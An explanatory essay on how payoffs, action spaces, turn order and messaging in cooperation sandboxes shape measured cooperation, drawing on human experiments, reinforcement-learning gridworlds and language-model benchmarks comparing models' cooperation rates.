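# How action spaces, turn structure and communication channels in sandboxes shape observed cooperation

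## What a cooperation sandbox is made of

A cooperation sandbox is a simulated environment in which researchers place several AI agents whose interests partly conflict and record how often those agents act for the common good. The method is older than language models. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play what is now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980 set hand-written programs against each other. Later work used agents that learn by trial and error, and then large language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this lineage and adds its own benchmark.

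Researchers usually summarize such an experiment with a cooperation rate, the share of decisions that they count as cooperative. This rate depends on both the model and the environment, every part of which somebody chose, though readers tend to attribute it to the model alone.

The designer of a cooperation sandbox chooses seven parts. The agents are language models, each wrapped in a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state of the task. The payoffs are the points or tokens that each combination of moves earns, and the prompt normally includes an instruction to earn as many as possible. The action space is the full set of moves an agent may make. Turn structure is the rule for who acts when. A communication channel is any means of sending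 messages, defined by who can send, who can read, when, and at what cost. After each round the agents get a report, which may cover everyone's moves or only a total. The score is the formula that turns a transcript into a cooperation rate.

### Two players

Most sandboxes are built around a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting (benefiting itself at the group's expense) but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Tewolde and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the row player's points given first.

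| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns Row one more point whatever Column does, so game theorists call it a dominant move. The same is true for Column. So two players who each look after their own points end with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other player's by two.

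A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here, since a player who switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting raises its payoff from 2 to 3. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and players may not reach it. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real players would learn to do so, and their two colleagues did not settle into unconditional defection.

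The stag hunt looks similar but poses a different problem. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. Neither move is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter has no reason to betray a partner who is going for the stag, so the difficulty is trusting that the partner will. Hunting stag earns more points on average only if the probability that the partner does the same is above three quarters, because at three quarters its expected value is 4 × ¾ = 3, the same as a hare. A researcher who counts every choice of hare as a defection will therefore mistake some caution for selfishness.

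A sandbox can also let players talk before they move. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. An announced plan is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want to be believed only if it were true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" is neither. A player whose promise has been believed still gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it, and a player who plans to defect wants the other to cooperate just as much as an honest one does.

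The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. Whether it is also self-signaling depends on the payoffs. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a hunter who goes after rabbits earns 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, so even someone who plans to hunt rabbits has a reason to promise stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is worth nothing. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

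On this theory, a free message channel should have no effect on self-interested players in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but may have a large effect in a stag hunt. If agents cooperate more after talking in the prisoner's dilemma, something besides the payoffs is influencing them, as happens with people. Farrell and Rabin note that human players, at moderate stakes, often behave as if each wanted to cooperate as long as the other does, which turns the dilemma into something close to a stag hunt.

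### Five agents and a pot

The public goods game is the standard choice for larger groups. Each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players and divides the result equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, use a version with convenient numbers. There are five agents, each receives 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier is 1.6. An agent's payoff for the round is

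(20 − its own contribution) + 1.6 × (all contributions) ÷ 5.

If all five players contribute everything, the pot of 100 tokens grows to 160 and each player receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player receives 25.6. The contributors end with 25.6, while the defector, who kept the original 20, ends with 45.6. The full set of all-or-nothing outcomes is as follows.

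| Agents contributing 20 | Each contributor gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | n/a | 160 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 39.2 | 136 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 32.8 | 124 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 112 |
| 0 | n/a | 20 | 100 |

Each token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the five agents. The giver gets back 0.32 and so loses 0.68, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. An agent that contributes all 20 of its tokens loses 13.6, whatever the other four do. It ends with 32 instead of 45.6 if they all contribute everything, and with 6.4 instead of 20 if none of them contribute. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant move, and the only equilibrium is an empty pot. Contributors do better than they would under universal defection only when at least four of the five contribute. With three contributors, each of them gets 19.2, which is less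 than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

In a shared-resource game, agents take from a common stock instead of giving to a pot, and whatever they leave regrows. Each agent keeps what it takes, but a shrinking stock hurts everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation platform that includes a fishery. Five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock doubles every month, so they can take 10 tons each indefinitely. Because the stock carries over from month to month, even a selfish agent has reason to spare the lake if it can plan ahead. Overfishing may therefore come from greed or from poor arithmetic.

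### What the payoff table leaves open

The textbook prisoner's dilemma has four pairs of payoffs, and it also assumes that each player has two moves, that they choose simultaneously and that they play once. The Stanford Encyclopedia, discussing the many-player versions, calls these assumptions idealizations and says that relaxing any of them may make cooperation possible. Anyone who runs the game with language models has to decide on each of them, and on several further points.

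1. How many rounds will there be, and will the agents know which is the last? In their repeated games Tewolde and colleagues continue after each round with probability 0.8. Take a partner who cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. An agent that always cooperates with this partner can expect 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points, and one that defects from the start can expect 3 + 4 = 7. The payoff table is the same as before, yet cooperation is now an equilibrium for selfish players. (So is permanent defection.)

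2. Do the agents move at once, in turn or in real time? Concordia, a software framework for simulations with language-model agents, has an engine for each, as *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) explains. The labels need care. In the earlier version documented in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), agents in the "quasi-simultaneous" mode still acted in a specific order within each time step. Order matters more in some games than in others: a hunter who sees the partner set off after the stag no longer has to guess, whereas the second mover in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma still gains a point by defecting.

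3. Can they talk, and on what terms? Seyedin and colleagues compare silence, public messages, private messages and both together. Researchers can also delay the messages, as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma of *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), or leave each agent to decide at every step whether to speak, as in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025). In *The Energy Society* (2026) the tokens an agent generates count against its own survival, so its messages are not cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense.

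4. What can an agent do besides cooperate and defect? Add a third move, walking away, that gives both players 1.5 points. Against a defector it beats defecting, 1.5 to 1. Defection is then no longer dominant, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Some sandboxes go much further. Agents in the survival arena of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) pick one action a turn from gathering, moving, attacking, trading, resting and training, and attacks made up between 9.5% and 14.6% of actions across the five pressure levels in the main table. The same models in a two-move game would have had no way to attack anyone.

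5. Can agents punish one another? In most of Seyedin and colleagues' experiments one agent serves as manager and can spend a token to take three from somebody else. Five such tokens cost a free rider 15, which is more than the 13.6 it gained by keeping its endowment.

6. Can they bind themselves, for instance by signing a contract that moves points from one player to another depending on what each does?

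7. What do they learn after each round? Under a manager, Seyedin and colleagues' ordinary workers see only the total contribution, so a worker who notices a shortfall cannot tell from it who caused it. In the networked prisoner's dilemma of *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), each agent receives its neighbors' individual choices and their normalized payoffs.

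8. Who is playing, and with what instructions? The group may consist of copies of one model or of several different ones. Seyedin and colleagues, like Tewolde and colleagues, direct each agent to maximize its own earnings. An instruction to do well as a team would leave the printed payoffs alone and still change the game.

Researchers also score the agents' behavior, and the agents never see the score. Seyedin and colleagues count a decision as cooperative if the agent contributes more than zero. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing in silence with copies of itself and no manager, cooperated 100% of the time, but it gave 10 of its 20 tokens on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time and gave 12. Measured by the share of tokens contributed, Gemini ranks higher, at 60% to Claude's 50%. Five agents who each give 10 tokens score 100% on the first measure but earn 26 each, halfway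 between the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed and the 32 they would earn if everyone contributed everything. Piatti and colleagues report survival, efficiency, equality and overuse side by side instead of relying on one figure.

The clearest evidence of how much a design decision affects measured cooperation comes from pairs of runs that differ only in that decision. If the difference is the removal of a component, such as messaging, the comparison is called an ablation. Even then, the effect has to be large enough to distinguish from noise, which can be considerable. Seyedin and colleagues report two experiments in which Gemini plays with copies of itself, without communication or a manager. The described settings match, with five trials of 20 rounds in each, but the cooperation rate is 96% in one and 55.5% in the other. This gap of about 40 points between what appear to be identical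 setups is larger than many of the effects that researchers attribute to a change of rules.

There are three broad views of what determines a cooperation rate. The first is that the rules determine it, so most capable models would behave much alike under the same payoffs, channels and sanctions. The second is that the model determines it, through a disposition to cooperate or defect that persists when the rules change. The third is that the rules and the model interact, so a rule that makes one model cooperate may have no effect on another, or may make it cooperate less.

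## The view that the rules produce the cooperation

People who hold the first view point out that the same agents cooperate at different rates under different rules, and that the difference is often large. They conclude that a score recorded under one set of rules mainly reflects those rules.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how fishers, farmers and herders manage shared resources, argues in *Analyzing Collective Action* (2009) that the context in which people face a social dilemma explains more about how far they cooperate than the standard model of rational behavior does. The paper lists seven features of context that matter, and only one of them, how much the participants differ, concerns the people themselves. The other six are how many people take part, whether one person's use leaves less for the rest, whether participants can meet face to face, what they know of each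 other's past actions, who has links to whom, and whether anyone can leave.

Game theorists expect behavior to change when payoffs change. Ostrom's claim is stronger because, under standard theory, some of the changes with the largest effects should have no effect.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the effects of talk alone, of fines alone and of the two together. Eight people each receive 10 or 25 tokens a round and divide them between two investments. One pays a fixed five cents a token. The other is a common pool, which pays less per token the more the group puts in. With the numbers the experimenters chose, a player who puts x tokens into the pool when the group's total is X gains, over and above the fixed return, an amount proportional to

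x × (72 − X).

If the other seven players put in 8 tokens each, or 56 together, the eighth gains x × (16 − x) by putting in x tokens, which is largest at x = 8. Eight tokens each is therefore the equilibrium, and everyone gains 8 × 8 = 64 units. If the players instead averaged 4.5 tokens, for a total of 36, they would gain an average of 4.5 × 36 = 162 units each. The equilibrium therefore yields about 40% of the possible gain. If the total passes 72, the group does worse than if nobody had put in any tokens.

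Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports what groups earned under each set of rules, as a share of the maximum.

| What the players could do | Tokens per player | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Decide in silence | 10 | 37% |
| Decide in silence | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 25 | 39% |
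| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85% |
| Adopt their own plan and fines | 25 | 93% |

The talk was cheap talk in the strict sense. After ten silent rounds, the players left their terminals, sat facing one another, agreed on a plan and went back to decide anonymously. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so they could not identify a cheat. Yet in the 10-token groups, players exceeded the agreed amount on only 19 of 368 occasions. When the total was too high, the others complained to the whole group ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough to make the culprit return to the agreement.

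Players broke agreements more often with 25 tokens than with 10 (13% of the time against 5%), because they could gain more by cheating. Under the payoff formula, if the other seven players keep to 4.5 tokens each, a player gains 162 units by keeping the agreement, but can gain 305 by cheating with 10 tokens and 410 with 25. The equilibrium is eight tokens each in both versions, but the larger endowment lets a player do more damage. This difference in the action space had a large effect even without communication.

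Fines did much less on their own. A player could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on somebody else. People did this even though no selfish player should, since the punisher bears the cost of a benefit everyone shares. Groups still reached only 39%, about what the equilibrium would have given them, and the fees and fines cancelled out the improvement. Groups with the same power to fine reached 85% after a single discussion, or 69% after subtracting the costs.

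The 93% in the last row warrants more caution than the other results. The experimenters called back people who had already played and let them decide whether to have fines at all. Four of the six groups adopted a plan and earned 93% of the maximum. The two that declined earned 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. Because the groups chose for themselves, the gap in earnings may come partly from who was in them.

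Some evidence suggests that the results of the silent games do not depend on the players being human. Ostrom describes simulations in which Peter Deadman (1997) replaced the people with programs. The programs followed rules of thumb like the ones the players had reported, such as investing more in the pool whenever it had just paid better than five cents. Group earnings rose and fell in the same pulses, and the gap between the 10-token and 25-token games appeared again. The exact results depended on which rules of thumb Deadman used.

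Communication generally increases cooperation, at least among people. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from experiments going back to the late 1950s and found an average effect of d = 1.01. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who has talked face to face cooperates more than about 89% of people who have not communicated, and the average person who has exchanged written messages cooperates more than about 68% of them. Communication also helped more in larger groups. David Sally's earlier meta-analysis (1995) found a similarly strong effect, and the two together put the gain from face-to-face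 discussion at around 40 percentage points.

### Punishment works in one game and fails in another

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) presents the best-known case for punishment. Four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens, but if one contributes nothing while the rest contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

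For ten periods, the players only make contributions. For another ten, a second stage lets them see what each person gave and assign punishment points. The first point costs the punisher one token and takes a tenth of the target's income for that period. If the three contributors each assign one point to the lone free rider, that player keeps 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. The threat of punishment works only if some players are willing to spend tokens on it. Fehr and Gächter designed the experiment to remove selfish reasons for punishing. They announced the number of periods in advance, hid identities, and in some sessions reshuffled the groups every period so that a punisher would be unlikely to meet the same people again.

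Everyone played the game both with and without punishment. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing in the last period. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment, and in groups that remained together, 82.5% of players gave everything in the last period. The standard prediction is zero contributions in every condition. Fehr and Gächter attribute the difference to anger. They argue that free riding provokes strong negative emotions in contributors, and that potential free riders respond to the threat of punishment.

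Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, got a very different result from a game in which players harvest in real time. Groups of five, 165 people in all, moved figures around a grid to collect tokens, which grew back faster where enough other tokens remained nearby. The grid began with 210 tokens. In a four-minute period, a group that harvested as fast as possible would collect little more than 210, while a patient group could collect about 665. Depending on the treatment, players could exchange text messages before a period, pay one token to remove two from another player, do both, or do neither.

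Groups that began with neither messages nor punishment emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. When the experimenters then introduced messages, earnings rose significantly, often because players had agreed to wait before harvesting. Earnings fell when they introduced punishment alone, even before subtracting its cost. In a survey afterwards, players who could not communicate gave fear of retaliation as an important reason for not punishing.

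So the option to punish raised contributions to almost the maximum in one game, produced no net gain in another, and did harm in a third. The price of punishing may partly explain the differences. In Fehr and Gächter's game, the first punishment point took 4.4 tokens from a free rider who had 44, while the same price in the grid game took away only two. Ostrom also found that people punished more when each unit of fine cost them less. The measures differ too, since Fehr and Gächter's headline figures are for contributions and the others are for earnings. A defender of the rules-first view can fairly reply that these results show how much the details of a rule matter. But if so, the claim that punishment raises cooperation is too general to carry over even from one group of people to another.

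In the grid experiment, some groups lost the ability to send messages after three periods, and their earnings did not drop significantly. Groups that lost both messages and punishment earned significantly less afterwards. All of these groups played the final periods under identical rules, so their earlier rules evidently still mattered, but only through what the players remembered or had come to expect of each other.

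### The same game under two names

The name a designer gives a game can also affect cooperation, even though it changes no move or payoff. In *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had American students play a prisoner's dilemma of several rounds. Dormitory advisers who knew the students had picked some as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect. The researchers told half of the players that it was the Wall Street Game and the other half that it was the Community Game. Roughly a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and two thirds in the Community Game. The advisers' predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. An experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions, had similar results.

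This is strong evidence against judging people by reputation, and holders of the rules-first view have good reason to cite it, but it supports a broader claim than theirs. The two groups played under what a game theorist would call the same rules, yet one cooperated about twice as often as the other. Either names count as rules, in which case so does every word of the instructions, or something other than the rules can double a cooperation rate.

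### Agents that learned inside the environment

Reinforcement-learning agents seem to offer a cleaner test than human players, who come to the laboratory with habits, because the agents begin with no strategy and learn by trial and error. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of these agents in two gridworlds, which are simple video games on a grid of squares. Each agent used a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of eight actions, none of them labeled "cooperate" or "defect". The actions were stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing a beam.

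In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent hit twice by the other's beam disappears for a while. Hitting earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. The experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away, and measured aggression by how often the agents fired. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce and absences long, and much less aggressive where apples were plentiful and absences short.

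In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, any wolf within a set radius shares in the reward, which is larger if both wolves are nearby. Increasing the radius or the bonus for hunting together made the wolves learn to hunt as a pair more often.

Neither game had a predefined payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues estimated one for each from the agents' behavior.

1. They took agents trained in the plentiful worlds as the cooperators and agents trained in the harsh worlds as the defectors.
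2. They paired cooperators with cooperators, cooperators with defectors and defectors with defectors, and let each pair play an episode of 1,000 steps.
3. They entered each agent's total reward in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeated the matches until the averages settled.
4. They did this for each combination of apple growth and absence time, which gave a separate table for each environment.

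They could then check whether a table was a social dilemma. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator. A table is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3, has both. The stag hunt, with R = 4, P = 3, S = 0 and T = 3, has only fear. A dilemma with only greed is called chicken.

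Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three kinds, depending on the settings. This is very direct support for the rules-first view, because it shows that a small change in how an environment works can change which game the agents are playing, even if the designer never edits a payoff table.

The same paper also contains a result that points the other way. When Leibo and colleagues kept the environments the same but gave some agents larger neural networks, those agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that in Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack the harder skill is hunting together. A larger network helps an agent learn the harder skill, and the environment determines whether that skill leads to cooperation or defection, so neither explains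 the result alone. Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma payoff table, but the table doesn't show how hard each behavior is to learn.

### The view applied to language models

Current defenders of the rules-first view for language-model agents focus mostly on what a designer can control. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, imagines a market where agents from different companies, working for users with different goals, buy services from each other and share resources. The market's operator cannot rewrite the agents' objectives. Prompts and training that encourage cooperation may help the agents that receive them, but the operator of an open system cannot count on every agent having received them. Tewolde therefore proposes redesigning the interaction rather than the agents' goals.

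Such a mechanism might let agents meet repeatedly, see each other's records, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts. None of these requires an agent to care about anyone else. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium, any one of the four mechanisms can make that outcome an equilibrium too. In CoopEval, with the same six models and games, contracts raised average performance from 0.072 to 0.801, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

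Another argument for this view is based on selection. Users and companies copy the agents that earn the most. In a game where defecting earns more than cooperating, a generous model is copied less often than selfish ones, so its generous disposition may not last in the population even if it is real. When the rules make cooperating earn more, selection favors cooperators. However, this argument is about populations over time, so it doesn't show that the rules produced a particular score in a particular sandbox.

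Tewolde also concedes that the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. The rules make cooperation available to a self-interested agent, but a language model may still fail to recognize the equilibrium, choose it or carry it out correctly.

### From people to language models

The human experiments show that rules can matter a great deal, but the same rule may affect a language model differently or not at all. The rules worked on people because they let them act on tendencies they already had. Talk helped in Ostrom's experiments because most players kept promises that nobody could enforce and disliked being scolded. Punishment helped in Fehr and Gächter's because contributors were angry enough to pay for it. Players as selfish as the standard theory assumes would have ignored the talk and never paid to fine anyone.

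A language model may have acquired similar tendencies from human writing, and later training may have strengthened or weakened them. The usual instruction to maximize one's own earnings also discourages them. Each model has to be tested separately, and some respond to punishment differently from people. Even for talk, 1.21 is the wrong figure to use, because most of these agents exchange only text, and among people written messages had well under half the effect of meeting in person.

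The gridworld results are no easier to transfer to language models. Leibo and colleagues' agents learned everything they knew inside the environment, so the environment naturally determined what they learned. A language model has normally finished training before it enters a sandbox, so the sandbox's rules can affect what it does there but played no part in its training.

The inference has a more general problem, which would remain even if models responded exactly as people do. An experiment that changes the rules and keeps the agents the same can show that rules matter, but not that they matter more than agents, because it doesn't vary the agents. When a study varies both, the result depends on how widely it varies each. Silence and binding contracts are very different conditions, while six models trained on similar text for similar work may differ little. In a study that compares these,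 the rules will account for most of the variation. A study with very different models and two similar chat channels could easily find the reverse.

A fair test would run several models under several sets of rules. Suppose one model cooperates 20% of the time in silence and 80% with messages, and another goes from 30% to 90%. The rules then explain nearly all the variation, as this view predicts. If the first model instead goes from 20% to 25% and the second from 80% to 85%, the view is wrong for those models and that rule, because cooperation depends far more on the model than on the rule. The view would have a different problem if messages raised one model's rate from 20% to 80% but lowered the other's from 60% to 40%, because messages would then have no single effect. Each combination of model and rules would need repeated runs, because even seemingly identical setups can give very different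 rates.

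## The view that the model produces it, and the view that model and rules interact

The simplest way to test whether the model produces cooperation is to keep the rules fixed and change only the model. If cooperation rates stay about the same, the model cannot be the main cause. Researchers have run this test in several settings, and the rates vary a great deal between models.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

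Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games and collected about 827,000 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas with different temptations to defect, three public goods games with different returns, and a game with a shared resource that collapses if the players take too much. Most games last ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds, the payoffs in words and all earlier moves, and the model then chooses its next move. The moves are labelled with neutral letters such as J and F, so a model cannot pick an option because its name sounds nicer.

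Cooperation rates over the ten games ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Developer | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3% | 71.5% |
| Google | 6 | 8.3% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5% | 53.7% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 19.9% |

The same models were much more alike in games where players only need to match each other's choices, with a standard deviation across models of 6% of the average. A general inability to follow a game is therefore unlikely to explain the low cooperators' results.

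Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation and suspects the cause is how each company trains its models after they have learned from general text. The cooperation rates of the four larger Claude models are within 2.5 percentage points of one another, but OpenAI's models span 52 points and Google's 48. Grouping the 25 rates by developer accounts for only about 40% of their variance, and even that overstates the developer's effect, because three developers have only one model each and a group of one always fits perfectly. Rates also change between generations. They fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. If these rates reflect dispositions, the dispositions belong to particular model versions rather than to companies.

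The comparison is also flawed because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other nine, including the four larger Claude models, played only the fixed strategies. As a result, Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for the opponents of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

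This matters because both models respond strongly to what the other player did. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. For Haiku the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. If these rates had held but opponents had cooperated only half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about (92.8 + 4.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 49% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%. The gap between the two reported rates would shrink from 32 points to about 12. The adjustment is rough, since opponents such as tit-for-tat respond to the model's own moves, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference between large and small Claude models comes from how often their opponents cooperated.

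The gap between the extremes remains despite this objection. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 1.0% after one defected, so more cooperative opponents would hardly have changed its score. In the first round, with no earlier moves to respond to, it cooperated 2.4% of the time and Opus 100%.

That is the best evidence for the model-first view, and it shows that models differ under the same rules. But a disposition has to persist when the rules change. Opus's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 34 points across individual trials, which differ in game and opponent. The standard deviation among the 25 models' averages is about 20 points. For a model like Opus, cooperation varies more across trials than its average differs from those of most other models.

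### Groups of seven and a lattice of 625

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds without communicating. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups, and each group plays its own game with 20 tokens per agent and a multiplier of 1.6. In only one of the groups, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The prompt doesn't give the agents a goal.

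The researchers count an agent as a free rider in a round if it gives five tokens or fewer. The first four models in the table are conventional, and the others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Share choosing the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
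| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

All the models had the same choices, but because they chose differently, they ended up playing under different rules. Agents running o1-mini spent most rounds in the group without sanctions, where free riding goes unpunished. The incentive to contribute also depends on how many agents are in the group. If all seven are in one group, a contributor gets back 1.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.23 of each token it gives, but if only two are, it gets back 0.8. Still, the choice of group can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini spent 41% of its time in the group without sanctions and never free-rode.

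The title of *Corrupted by Reasoning* attributes the free riding to reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. The free riding is concentrated in the two o1 models. In o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although nearly a third of agents were free riders at the highest setting. Affonso tested two models with and without extended thinking and found almost no difference: 39.3% against 39.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 26.5% against 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, the contrast in *Corrupted by Reasoning* may have been specific to models of its time.

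The third comparison is much larger. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* fills a lattice of 625 positions with copies of one model, and repeats this for nine models with downloadable weights. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, and all other outcomes earn nothing. Although the incentives were identical, the populations settled at markedly different levels of cooperation. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and Llama 4 came closest to the human volunteers who had played the same game. Even versions of Llama 3.1 that outsiders had modified to refuse fewer requests behaved differently from the originals.

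The researchers then kept Llama 4 and varied the network. Its agents cooperated 29% of the time on the lattice and 31% on an uneven network, where some agents have many more neighbors than others. Changing the connections every round lowered cooperation to 24% on the lattice but raised it to 36% on the uneven network. Among people, the same change had lowered cooperation on both, from 37% to 29% on the lattice and from 41% to 32% on the uneven network. The differences are small enough for noise to matter, but a rule that moves cooperation in opposite directions for people and a model is what one would expect under the third view.

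### How to divide the credit

According to the interaction view, asking how much a rule raises cooperation makes sense only for a given model. Suppose that letting silent agents talk raises model A's cooperation rate from 10% to 90%, but model B's only from 80% to 85%.

| | Silence | Talk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Average | 45% | 87.5% | 66.25% |

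B is far more cooperative than A when agents cannot talk, but slightly less cooperative when they can. A researcher who tested only one condition and assumed the same ranking held in the other would be wrong. An analysis of variance, the usual method for such tables, divides the differences among the four cells as follows.

1. The average for each rule lies 21.25 points from the overall average of 66.25. Squared, this is about 452, the part due to rules.
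2. The average for each model lies 16.25 points from the overall average. Squared, this is about 264, the part due to models.
3. If the two effects simply added up, A would cooperate 66.25 − 21.25 − 16.25 = 28.75% of the time in silence. It actually cooperates 10% of the time, 18.75 points less. The other three cells miss their predicted values by the same amount. Squared, this is about 352, the part due to interaction.
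4. The three parts add up to about 1,067, of which rules account for 42%, models for 25% and interaction for 33%.

Part of an interaction like this can come from the limits of the scale, since B starts at 80% and can gain at most 20 points. But those limits cannot explain why A ranks below B in one column and above it in the other, because stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of the scores.

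These shares depend on which models and rules are compared. Suppose a model C cooperates 15% of the time in silence and 92% with talk, much like A. Suppose also that slightly rewording the silent game gives 12% for A and 81% for B. The shares would then be very different, even though model A is the same.

| Comparison | Rules | Models | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, silence and talk | 42% | 25% | 33% |
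| A and C, silence and talk | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
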